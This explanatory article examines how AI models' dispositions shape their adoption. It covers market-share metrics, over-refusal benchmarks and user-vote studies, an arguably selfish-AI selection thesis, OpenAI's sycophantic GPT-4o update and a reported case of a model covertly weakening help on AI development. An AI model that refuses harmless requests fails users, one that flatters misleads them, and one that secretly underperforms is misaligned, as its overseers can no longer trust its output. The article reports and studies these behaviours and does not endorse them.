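# How AI Models' Values Affect Their Adoption When Humans Choose What to Deploy

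## What does it mean for a model's values to affect its adoption?

An AI model's values affect its adoption when the people choosing between models respond to how a model behaves as well as to its capabilities and price. These models are mostly large language models, which produce text in response to text, and the products that run on them, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok. Individuals choose among them on a phone or in a browser, while companies and government agencies do so through contracts, often for access to an API, the interface through which one program sends requests to another.

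A disposition is a stable tendency in how a model behaves, such as refusing certain requests, flattering the user, hedging, or writing at length. A model's values are the dispositions that express what it treats as good, permitted or important. Declining to write a computer virus shows a value, while answering everything in bullet points is a habit of style. The distinction is not always clear. A model might constantly praise users because it learned some standard of kindness or just because it was trained on user ratings, and the buyer sees the same praise either way.

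Capability is how well a model can perform tasks when it tries. A model that could write a virus but declines still has the capability, so a test that scores the refusal as a failure measures willingness as well as capability.

Adoption means use by people or organizations. Analysts measure it in users, sessions, revenue, deployments or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write, and developers' usual unit for billing). In a human-mediated market, humans, not AI systems, decide which models to buy, install or keep. An AI agent that chose its own software suppliers might use quite different criteria.

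### Behavior, maker and country

When buyers choose a model, they usually consider its behavior together with its country of origin and the conduct of the company that makes it.

A developer's conduct can affect adoption even when its model's behavior stays the same, and an observer can easily mistake the effect for a reaction to the model's values. Huang (2026), in *State of AI 2026*, a review for an app-data firm, reported that Americans deleted ChatGPT in much greater numbers after OpenAI signed a deal with the Department of War. Uninstalls peaked in the week of March 9–15, 2026, at about three times their usual level. Many of those users appeared to move to Claude, whose maker had declined a partnership with the Pentagon. Users who left over the contract were judging OpenAI, so retuning ChatGPT's behavior would not have addressed their objection. Similarly, an agency that bars every Chinese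 model, including DeepSeek's, excludes them because of their country of origin, however they behave.

A thought experiment can separate these influences by changing one at a time. If a model with the same weights (the numbers set during training that determine its output) carried another company's name, any change in demand would come from the maker or its country. If the company stayed the same and the model were replaced, any change would come from the model.

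Behavior and capability tend to change together. The Information reported that ChatGPT's growth slowed after the release of GPT-5 in August 2025, when users complained of a smaller jump in capability than they had expected and a colder personality than GPT-4o's. OpenAI had hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 but had 910 million early in 2026. Its leaders told investors that two later updates had revived growth. Growth figures alone cannot separate the effect of the colder personality from that of the smaller capability gain.

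### Helping, not mattering, hitchhiking

A model's values may themselves attract or repel buyers. A nurse might cancel a subscription because the model keeps refusing to answer questions about dosage, while a bank's lawyers might approve the same model because of its refusals. The values may also make no difference, because few buyers encounter them or because those who do don't care.

A value can also spread even though no buyer wants it, because it comes with a capable model. Geneticists call a similar effect hitchhiking, in which a gene variant that doesn't help the organism becomes common because it sits next to a useful one on the chromosome. Suppose the best coding model happens to be wary of medical questions. As programmers buy it, that wariness becomes more common among the models in use. If a less wary model had been the best at coding, the same programmers would have made wariness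 rarer.

Changing a value affects a developer's sales if buyers care about that value, but not if the value is hitchhiking, meaning that buyers choose the models that have it for other reasons. In both cases the value is common among the best-selling models, so a correlation between values and market share does little to show whether buyers care about the value.

### Do markets select AI traits?

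The idea that competition determines which traits AI systems end up with comes from evolutionary theory. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) bases this idea on the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes or even reproduction, and AI models can meet them. Models differ from one another, and new ones resemble older ones, even when trained from scratch, because developers reuse architectures, data and training environments. Some models also have higher "fitness", which here means only that they win more users and imitators.

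Hendrycks's most everyday example is the web browser. Google's Chrome added features and drew users, while Microsoft's Internet Explorer grew slow and incompatible. In 2022 Microsoft retired Internet Explorer in favor of Edge, which shares Chrome's underlying technology. Chrome's traits spread both because Chrome succeeded and because Microsoft copied them.

Hendrycks then asks which traits would help an AI spread. Being useful would help, but so would merely appearing useful. He notes that developers train models on human approval, which rewards answers that match people's false beliefs when those people are uninformed. He also expects weak scruples to help, because an agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that may never break it, and will generally outperform it. He concludes that the most influential AIs will tend to be selfish, by which he means that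 they behave in ways that spread their own kind at the expense of humans, whether or not they intend anything. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) draws on the same argument and warns of a "survival of the most addictive" dynamic among competing technologies.

The main skeptical answer comes from two philosophers. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, grant that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions and that many forms of market competition do too. They deny that selfishness follows. Lewontin's conditions leave open who or what does the selecting, and in their view everything turns on that. Blind selection in the wild favors creatures that look after themselves. A breeder gets what the breeder wants: people have bred many dogs for meekness and obedience, and have killed or kept from mating the ones that bit. Present AI systems, they argue, are domesticated in this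 sense, since humans decide which ones to develop, approve and release. (They add that domesticated does not mean safe. People have bred fighting dogs, and an army could select AI for lethality.)

They also question how closely AI lineages resemble biological ones. Companies borrow freely from competitors, and engineers replace whole designs at once, with some understanding of what the change will do. The more this happens, the less of the outcome we can attribute to small variations and differential survival.

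In *Evolvable AI*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Boudry replied that they had overstated how close the dangerous kind of evolution is. In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), they invoked the precautionary principle, under which lack of certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious damage. Boudry still takes natural selection seriously, and in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) he calls it a proven mechanism for producing selfish and aggressive creatures, in silicon as much as in carbon.

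A human-mediated market is a breeder scenario, and in that scenario the skeptics have the stronger argument about selfishness. Human choice favors selfish models only if people want such models or cannot recognize them. The second condition is a large exception, because buyers choose on what they notice. Hendrycks's point about merely seeming useful therefore still holds, and Boudry and Friederich allow that a product may beat its rivals by "just manipulating consumers into buying". They also accept that competition can produce results that no company intended. It remains an empirical question which dispositions buyers reward, and how strongly.

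### The logit model of choice

Economists often describe choice among rival products with the logit model. Each buyer assigns each product a utility, a number for how attractive it is. Part of that number, u, is common to all buyers and part is personal, and the buyer takes the product with the highest total. If the personal parts are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve, the market share of model i comes out as

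share of i = exp(u of i) / sum of exp(u) over all models

where exp is the exponential function. For AI models, u might have four ingredients:

u = a × capability − b × price + c × disposition + d × access

Access covers whether the model is already on the buyer's phone or in their office software, and whether their employer allows it. The letters a to d stand for how much buyers care about each ingredient. The letter c is positive if the value helps adoption, negative if it hurts adoption, and zero if it makes no difference. Under hitchhiking, c is also zero, but models with the value happen to score high on capability, so an analyst who leaves capability out of the equation will wrongly find that c is positive.

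When two models compete with equal utility, each gets half the market. If one gains a utility edge of 0.1, perhaps because buyers like its manner a little better, its share rises to 1.105 / (1.105 + 1), or 52.5%, since exp(0.1) is about 1.105. An edge of 1 would raise it to 73%. An edge of 0.1 adds less to the share of a model that already dominates, lifting it from 90% to only 90.9%. The gain from a small edge is roughly the edge times the model's share times the rest of the market, so it is greatest at an even split.

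Utility has no natural unit, but one can convert it into money. Suppose, for illustration, that an extra dollar a month lowers u by 0.02. Then a disposition that raises u by 0.1 is worth five dollars a month to the buyer, and a competitor whose model lacks it could make up the difference by charging five dollars a month less.

The simple formula has weaknesses that matter for values. One is that it doesn't account for buyers disagreeing about them. Suppose half the buyers get an extra 1 of utility from a cautious model and the other half lose 1. In a market of two otherwise equal models, the cautious one gets 73% of the first group and 27% of the second, which is half the market overall. Caution drives the choice in both groups, even though its effects cancel out in the total. The formula also implies that a new model takes customers from all existing models in proportion to their size, so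 a near copy of Claude would take the same percentage of ChatGPT's customers as of Claude's, which is hard to believe. Finally, it assumes that each buyer picks a single model and makes a fresh choice each time, whereas many people use several or never reconsider.

### Selection and developer editing

The logit model yields shares. To get from shares to the dispositions that users actually meet, one needs a second piece of arithmetic, the Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price published in 1970. Hendrycks leans on it because it contains no reference to genes: it describes how the average of any trait changes in any population. With market shares as the weights, it reads

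change in average = sum of (new share − old share) × old trait + sum of new share × (new trait − old trait)

The first sum is selection, the change from models gaining and losing share while their behavior stays the same. The second is developer editing, the change from developers altering their models while users don't switch.

An invented market with three models makes this concrete. The trait is the percentage of requests that a model refuses.

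| Model | Refusal rate | Old share | New share | Change in share × refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 50% | 46% | −0.40 points |
| B | 4% | 30% | 32% | +0.08 points |
| C | 2% | 20% | 22% | +0.04 points |
| All | | 100% | 100% | −0.28 points |

The average refusal rate, weighted by market share, starts at 6.6%. It falls to 6.32% after some users move from model A to the more permissive models, so selection lowers it by 0.28 points. The developer of A then cuts the model's refusal rate from 10% to 6%. Because A still has 46% of the market, this cut lowers the average by 0.46 × 4, or 1.84 points, to 4.48%, which is more than six times the drop caused by users switching models.

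The split between editing and selection depends slightly on which is counted first. If the edit is weighted by A's old share of 50%, it accounts for 2.00 points and selection accounts for the remaining 0.12. The total is 2.12 either way, and most of it comes from editing.

The market may still have influenced the edit in this example. The developer of A may have cut refusals because it had lost four points of share, in which case users caused the change even though the equation counts it as editing. The copying between companies that Boudry and Friederich describe also counts as editing. But a court ruling could have prompted the cut instead, and then users had nothing to do with it. The selection term doesn't identify causes either, since it would be −0.28 whether users left A over its refusals or its price. Finding out why users moved takes experiments or demand studies.

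### What market share counts

Both formulas need market shares, and for AI models the published shares disagree wildly.

Sensor Tower (2026), the firm Huang writes for, counts unique users across mobile apps and the web, a measure it calls True Audience. By that measure, ChatGPT's market share fell below half for the first time in March 2026. *ChatGPT's market share goes below 50% for the first time* (Sunil, 2026) gives the firm's figures for the end of May, when ChatGPT had 46% of the market and over 1.1 billion monthly users, Gemini had 27.7% and 662 million, and Claude had 10.3% and 245 million. Dividing each user count by its share gives about 2.4 billion in every case, which looks like the sum of all the assistants' audiences. If so, someone who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini is counted twice.

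Four months later, ChatGPT had more than 81% of sessions across six chatbots, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). Graphite, a marketing agency, estimated that ChatGPT had 61.35 billion of the 76 billion sessions in September 2026 across ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok, Perplexity and DeepSeek. (Those rounded figures give 80.7%, so the unrounded total must be slightly under 76 billion.) No rival reached 10%. Southern (2026), in *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison*, also reported the total.

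Sensor Tower counted people, while Graphite counted website visits plus app sessions. ChatGPT's share is higher by Graphite's measure because its users seem to open it far more often, not because it won back a third of the market over the summer. Dividing Graphite's session count by Sensor Tower's user count, which comes from a different month, gives roughly 56 sessions a month for each ChatGPT user. The five rivals together had under 15 billion sessions. Even if all of those had belonged to Gemini and Claude, their users would have averaged about 16.

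Graphite's method also has weaknesses, most of which the agency discloses. In Graphite's *AI Is Much Bigger Than You Think*, an earlier edition, a website visit ends after 30 minutes of inactivity or at midnight, while an app session is a period of actual use with no fixed cutoff, so the total combines two slightly different measures. Apps made up 83% of worldwide use, and the app data, which came from the traffic-measurement firm Similarweb, were the part Graphite could not check against independent records. Graphite's chief executive, who wrote the report, states a financial interest in arguing that AI use is large. The agency sensibly counted sessions rather than users, because many people use several assistants and it could not remove the duplicates.

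In that earlier edition, ChatGPT had 89.4% of sessions in the last quarter of 2025. The drop to 81% overstates rivals' gains because the newer list of six includes DeepSeek, which was not on the older list of five.

The choice of which products to compare matters as much as the unit of measurement. Pew Research Center's *ChatGPT tops the list of chatbots Americans use, across age groups* (2026) reports that in a February survey, 44% of US adults said they ever use ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Microsoft's Copilot, 14% Meta AI, 8% Grok and 6% Claude. Graphite's six products do not include Copilot or Meta AI, which ranked third and fourth in Pew's survey. Grok's reported share varies especially widely. Fortune (2026) cited Apptopia data that put it at 15.2% of the chatbot app market early in the year. Sensor Tower's count, which covers both apps and the web, put it below 5% in May.

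A product's share can fall without any users leaving. Truffi (2026), in *ChatGPT's AI Search Market Share*, a consultant's comparison of three conflicting estimates, notes that in Similarweb's series ChatGPT's share fell to 53% while its visits held flat, because the market grew. The decline still counts as selection in the Price equation, but it came from new use going elsewhere, so a study of why people quit ChatGPT would miss most of it.

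Visits can also grow faster than the number of people visiting. Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) reports that web visits to AI platforms rose 70% in a year while unique visitors rose 57%, so each visitor made about 8% more visits on average.

These are all consumer measures, and they leave out much of what companies buy. Rijo (2026), in *Claude gains 540% in visits with 0.46% from paid traffic, Similarweb finds*, puts Anthropic's API business at about 45% of its revenue. When a business runs Claude inside its own software, its requests don't count as visits to Claude's website.

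The right weight for a study of values depends on the question. Weighting by users measures how many people encounter a given disposition at all, and weighting by sessions measures how often they encounter it. Tokens come closest to measuring the volume of work that models do. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* points out that visits and time spent both miss growth in tokens per session, for instance from reasoning models, which tend to give longer responses. But response length is itself a disposition, so a model that becomes twice as wordy doubles its output and raises its share of tokens without gaining any users. In the Price equation with tokens as weights, this would appear as selection for wordiness.

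## Do users leave assistants that refuse too much?

Refusals lose an assistant votes in blind comparisons and cut some conversations short, but there is little evidence that they make many people stop using it altogether. The best natural test so far is the launch of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Users complained loudly about its safeguards, but the share of US businesses paying Anthropic kept rising.

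Most of the complaints were about over-refusal, which means declining a legitimate, harmless request. *Please refuse to answer me!* (2026) gives the example "How do I kill someone in Call of Duty?", a video game question that a model may decline because it contains the word "kill".

### Why models refuse harmless requests

Over-refusal comes partly from training. Developers reward a model for useful answers and penalize it for harmful ones, and the model often can't tell whether a request is harmful. Suppose a useful answer scores 1 point, a harmful one loses L points and a refusal scores 0. If p is the chance that the request is harmful, answering scores (1 − p) − p × L on average, which is above zero only when p is below 1 / (1 + L). If L is 9, the model scores best by refusing any request with more than a 10% chance of being harmful, even though nine out of ten requests at that threshold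 are harmless. Raising L to 99 lowers the threshold to 1%.

A developer can raise the threshold again by penalizing needless refusals. On harmless prompts, the method in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) averages a helpfulness score with a score from an AI judge that checks whether the model refused. In the example with L at 9, a 1-point penalty for refusing a harmless request would raise the threshold from 10% to about 18%.

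Training a model on AI judges' ratings can also push it toward refusals that users dislike. *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation* (Pasch, 2025) found that AI judges rated refusals on ethical grounds significantly more favorably than human users did, but found no such gap for refusals on technical grounds, such as a lack of live data.

Over-refusal also comes from software outside the model. Providers run classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen requests and can stop the main model from responding, and some also filter the finished answer. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) separates these blocks from refusals that the model writes itself. On OR-Bench-Hard, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, a classifier stopped Claude Opus 5 from answering 17.4% of prompts, and the model wrote refusals to another 6.2%. The classifier accounts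 for about three quarters of these refusals, and retraining the model to refuse less would not remove its blocks.

### How often models over-refuse

OR-Bench, by Cui and colleagues, and the older XSTest, by Röttger and colleagues, are the standard tests for over-refusal. Both contain harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones. OR-Bench uses an AI judge to classify each response as a direct answer, a direct refusal or an indirect refusal, which offers other suggestions without answering the question. Both kinds of refusal count against the model. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reuses this scoring.

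XSTest is now too easy to distinguish between current models. The models tested in *Door-in-the-Face Requests* refused only 0.4–2.8% of XSTest prompts, but they refused 15.2–45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer set of harmless prompts designed to provoke refusals. Models that take audio input can refuse even more often. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), Gemini 2.5 refused 66.2% of harmless spoken queries that seemed harmful, and Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8%. Every model refused less often when the testers also described the background in text.

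The test designers chose prompts likely to trigger refusals, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often models refuse ordinary users. A large sample of what people actually ask, such as the prompts on Chatbot Arena, is a better guide. Visitors to this website type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models, and vote for one or declare a tie.

### What a refusal costs in a blind vote

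*LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) used 49,938 of these match-ups, each with one prompt and one pair of answers. Pasch labeled 3,500 responses by hand and used them to train a language model, which sorted the rest with about 88% accuracy. The categories included ethical refusals, which cite safety, law or morals; technical refusals, which cite something the model cannot do, such as looking up today's gold price; and disclaimers, which raise one of these concerns but attempt the task anyway.

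| Response | Share of responses | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% |

Ethical refusals won 4% of the time against an ordinary answer, and technical refusals won 13%. After Pasch controlled for answer length and which models were competing, an ethical refusal still lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points, and a technical one by 21.

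Voters were somewhat more forgiving of ethical refusals when the prompt was plainly objectionable. These refusals won 11% of votes when OpenAI's moderation filter flagged the prompt and 7% when it did not. They won most often on prompts involving hate (17%, though from only 41 cases) and illegal activity (15%). Even on those prompts, they won less than half as often as ordinary answers usually do. About 70% of ethical refusals were to prompts the filter had not flagged, such as mild jokes and questions about cheating in video games.

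Each refusal sharply lowered a model's chance of winning, but refusals were rare. If ethical refusals made up 2.7% of a model's responses and each lowered its chance of winning by 37 percentage points, eliminating them would have raised its overall win rate by only about one point. Arena voters also see an alternative next to the refusal and can choose it with one click, whereas a subscriber has to open another app to find out whether a competitor would have answered.

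### From a lost vote to a lost customer

A refusal can lead a user to leave an assistant gradually. The user gets frustrated, perhaps rewords the request, then takes that task to a competitor and eventually stops using the first assistant. Researchers have measured frustration and rewording fairly well. They know less about how often people take tasks elsewhere, and have almost no data on users leaving altogether.

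The best field evidence comes from Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, who used two public collections of real chatbot conversations. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev compared how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer. This comparison works much like an experiment, provided that chance mostly determines whether the model refuses.

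Kireyev had enough data for precise estimates in 13 combinations of a model and a set of conversations. In seven of them, a refusal lowered the chance that the user would send another message by 3 to 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The drop was largest for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, at 17.4 points, and shrank to 13.4 and then 9.8 points in the two later versions of GPT-4 tested. The estimate for GPT-4.1-mini was close to zero and quite precise.

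Simply comparing users who were refused with users who were answered would have exaggerated the harm from refusals. For one model, Koala-13b, the gap was 21 points before adjustment and 3 after, because people who send risky prompts tend to stop early whatever the model does. The harm also depends on who is asking. For GPT-4o, it was 7.6 points in general traffic and 2.9 in a sample weighted toward risky prompts.

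In the sample of risky conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo, 78% of the non-blank messages that followed a refusal repeated or escalated the request, so a further message doesn't always mean the user was satisfied. A user who sends no further message may have gone to a competitor, or may just have lost interest and come back the next day. Kireyev measured whether conversations continued, not whether people closed their accounts. The study also covered only prompts with some sign of risk, so it mixes needless refusals with warranted ones.

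Kireyev cites a 2020 study of a banking chatbot by Li and colleagues that seems to link annoyance to departure more directly. About 45% of long-term abandonments came after a single failure to make progress, and 90% came after three or fewer. But these figures cover only the people who left. To predict departures, a developer would also need to know how many users met the same failures and stayed. The failures also weren't necessarily refusals.

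People who already use several assistants can easily take a refused task to another one, for example by sending a question to Grok while still paying for Claude. In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) surveyed users in late 2025, recruiting mostly through technology forums. Of the 170 who gave complete answers, 82.4% had used at least two assistants in the previous six months. Content filtering was one of their two most common complaints. The sample leans heavily toward enthusiasts, so people with only one assistant are probably more common in the general public.

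*User preferences for large language model refusals* (Kireyev and Vitorino, 2025) estimates how refusals affect market shares by fitting a choice model, similar to the logit model, to Arena votes. Proprietary models gave better answers and had larger shares overall, but they also refused more, which let weaker open-source models compete for risky prompts. Kireyev and Vitorino calculated that requiring every model to follow the same moderation policy could increase the proprietary models' dominance. The estimates come from votes, not purchases, but they suggest that customers may respond to refusals by taking one kind of task elsewhere while still using the developer's model for others.

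Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, turned to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, after its main cloud model refused to help investigate a security breach, according to Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty*. The switch delayed the company's response. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a similar experience with both Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. When the leading models refuse the same task, switching between them doesn't help, and the work goes to open models.

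### How developers made refusals less costly

When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said that its earlier models had often refused unnecessarily and that the new ones were much less likely to. In 2025, OpenAI introduced a training method it calls safe completions, which Yuan and colleagues describe in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. The method rewards answers that are safe and as helpful as safety allows, instead of training the model mainly to decide whether to accept or refuse a request. If a user asks how burglars open locks, the model might explain why cheap locks are weak but leave out instructions for opening a particular one.

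*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of responding to questionable requests in a study with about 480 participants. Giving general information without usable details cut negative perceptions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The type of response explained about 22% of the variation in whether participants judged a response ethically appropriate, while the asker's intent explained less than 0.1%. But the nine language models the paper also examined rarely gave this kind of partial answer, and the reward models used to train such systems undervalued it.

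*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) summarizes earlier user studies as showing that people generally prefer refusals that give reasons and alternatives. In Pasch's Arena data, the win rate of ethical refusals was 9 percentage points higher for each standard deviation increase in length. A developer can therefore make refusals more acceptable to users while still refusing the same requests. Some buyers, especially companies, may even see caution as an advantage.

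### The Claude Fable 5 launch

Anthropic tried a different way of softening refusals with Fable 5, which it released on June 9, 2026 as its most capable generally available model. The model came with classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy its abilities. When a classifier flagged something, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic said that it had deliberately made the safeguards strict and that they would catch some harmless requests, but that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a switch.

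Users complained immediately. Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026), in *Cybersecurity researchers aren't happy about the guardrails on Anthropic's Fable*, quoted a complaint that the model rejected anything even remotely related to security, including reading a blog post. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* reported that Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling, was switched to Opus at the start of nearly every coding session, even after typing "Hello". Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* states that the classifiers read files, search results and the assistant's memory as well as the latest message. This is a likely reason for the switches, since a disease modeler's files would presumably contain a lot of biology.

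Refusals could be worse for software developers. Anthropic's own apps switched to a weaker model automatically, but API customers had to set up the switch themselves, and until they did, a blocked request produced no answer. Anthropic also charged for some blocked requests, including those that its biology classifier stopped before the model wrote anything.

Another safeguard caused more anger even though it affected far less use. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the model gave deliberately weakened help with some advanced AI development and did not tell the user. Anthropic estimated that this affected about 0.03% of traffic. AI researchers accused the company of sabotage, and within about a day it apologized and promised to make the limits visible, but it did not remove them. The researchers were angry about Anthropic's conduct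 in hiding the limits as well as about the lost help.

The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished "exit", when dissatisfied customers leave, from "voice", when they complain. Anthropic reversed the secrecy before any loss of customers could have shown up in its figures, so complaints alone seem to have been enough to prompt the reversal. In terms of the Price equation, the change came from developer editing, with no measurable selection before it.

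Some people who mocked Fable 5's refusals still wanted access to it. On June 12 the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both for everyone. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reports that they also recalled in the letter that Fable's guardrails had been a "source of humor" on launch day. Signing the letter doesn't prove that they were using Fable, since many were worried about the precedent.

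### Did usage fall?

Fable 5's suspension rules out a clean comparison of usage before and after its launch. The model was available for three days in June and returned on July 1 with another classifier. Anthropic acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that this classifier flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often.

The payments company Ramp tracks which US businesses pay for AI. Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* shows that the share paying Anthropic rose 1.4 percentage points in June, to 42.4%. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* shows that it rose another 1.1 points in July, to 43.5%, while OpenAI's share barely moved. So businesses did not leave en masse. Ramp's data do not cover consumers, whether they pay or use the free version.

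Fable sold poorly in its first month back, making up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic, while GPT-5.6 Sol made up 25% of those they bought from OpenAI. Ramp attributes this to Fable's price, which was about twice Sol's. The switches to Opus can't directly account for much of the gap. If 5% of Fable's work had gone to Opus, returning all of it would have raised Fable's share from 6% to about 6.3%. The safeguards could still have mattered more if companies avoided Fable because they expected interruptions, but Ramp's figures can't separate that effect from the effect of price.

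Ramp's data also can't rule out a small loss of customers. If 3% of Anthropic's business customers relied heavily on blocked tasks and a third of them left, Anthropic would lose 1% of its business customers. That is about 0.4 percentage points of all businesses in Ramp's data, and a single month's growth would more than offset it. A company that moved all its biology work to a competitor but kept one Claude subscription wouldn't count as a loss. Paying for both is common. In June, 93.2% of the businesses that used platforms offering open-source and Chinese models also paid Anthropic.

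Users whose daily work the classifiers blocked had the strongest reason to leave. Anthropic launched Fable with almost all biology queries blocked, and in August it announced an update that cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the change mostly helped students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, and Anthropic said that Fable was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

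## Do warm and flattering personalities keep users?

Companies' tests on their own users suggest that warm, agreeable models can bring people back more often over days or weeks. It is much less clear whether they keep people for months. The longest controlled test of retention lasted 30 days. OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026 despite loud protests from users who loved its warmth. By then, only about one ChatGPT user in a thousand was still choosing it each day.

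A warm model is friendly and encouraging, while a sycophantic one agrees with users or praises them whether or not they deserve it. These traits often occur together, but a model can have either without the other. It can gently tell a user that a business plan will fail, or approve the same plan in a stiff, formal tone.

Studies of whether warm and flattering personalities keep users differ in what they measure. Some measure stated intention by asking people whether they would use a model again. Others record whether people return over the next few days, or still use the product a month or more later. A personality could do well on stated intention but lose users in the long run, for instance if people enjoy its praise at first and later tire of it.

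### How user approval produces flattery

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users heavily. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published later the same week, explained how the training works.

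OpenAI starts with a model that has learned to predict text and trains it on examples of ideal responses. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals cover things like whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. OpenAI decides how much each signal counts.

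For the April update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This feedback is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favor agreeable answers. OpenAI concluded that the update's changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.8. If the thumbs signal counts for 20% of the total, the honest answer wins by 0.74 to 0.64. If it counts for 50%, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.65. The two answers tie when it counts for 40%.

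Training can turn a small lead like this into a strong tendency to flatter. A common form of reinforcement learning maximizes the score minus a penalty, of strength β, for drifting away from the original model. At the optimum, the odds of a flattering answer are the original odds multiplied by exp(lead / β). Suppose the model can give only these two answers, flatters 10% of the time before training, and is trained with a β of 0.025. With the thumbs signal at 20%, flattery trails by 0.10 and drops to about 0.2% of answers. With the signal at 50%, it leads by 0.05 and rises to about 45%.

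A company can also favor flattery when it chooses which trained version of a model to release. In an A/B test, it gives different versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compares how the groups behave. OpenAI looks at thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Even if a company never trained a model to increase usage, it could end up with a flattering one by releasing whichever version people used most.

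### The HH test

The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reported that engineers made many candidates for the April update and narrowed them down to the few that scored best for intelligence and safety. In A/B tests of these, users preferred the responses of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees. Neither the Times nor OpenAI gave the size of the difference.

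The Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, objected that HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated users in over-the-top language. OpenAI released it anyway on April 25. The company has since confirmed that some expert testers had doubts and that it went ahead because of positive signals from users. It also admitted that it had no specific test for sycophancy before the release.

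Users immediately ridiculed the update. When one mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday, two days after the release, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday.

At least two explanations fit both the test and the ridicule. Most users may have liked HH, while a vocal minority hated it. Or people may enjoy flattery only until they recognize it, which became much easier once examples were circulating online. OpenAI responded to the complaints by withdrawing HH before anyone could find out whether its users would have kept returning. The hidden limits on Claude Fable 5 also drew complaints that led to a change before any loss of users could have shown up. OpenAI promised to block future launches over personality problems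 "even when metrics like A/B testing look good".

The rollback did not remove the flattery altogether. OpenAI went back to a version from March called GG, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic. The company kept GG despite its flattery because it didn't want to lose its gains in math, science and coding.

### What people say they would use again

Academic experiments can isolate flattery better than a company's product tests, because researchers can hold the rest of the model fixed. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two such experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves as the person Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read an AI response that either took their side or did not. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with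 a model over eight rounds.

In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic responses 9% higher for quality and rated their likelihood of using the model for similar questions 13% higher. They also trusted it more, by 6% to 9% depending on the experiment and the kind of trust. These percentages are differences in average ratings, so the 13% figure, which comes from a seven-point scale, doesn't mean that 13% more people would return.

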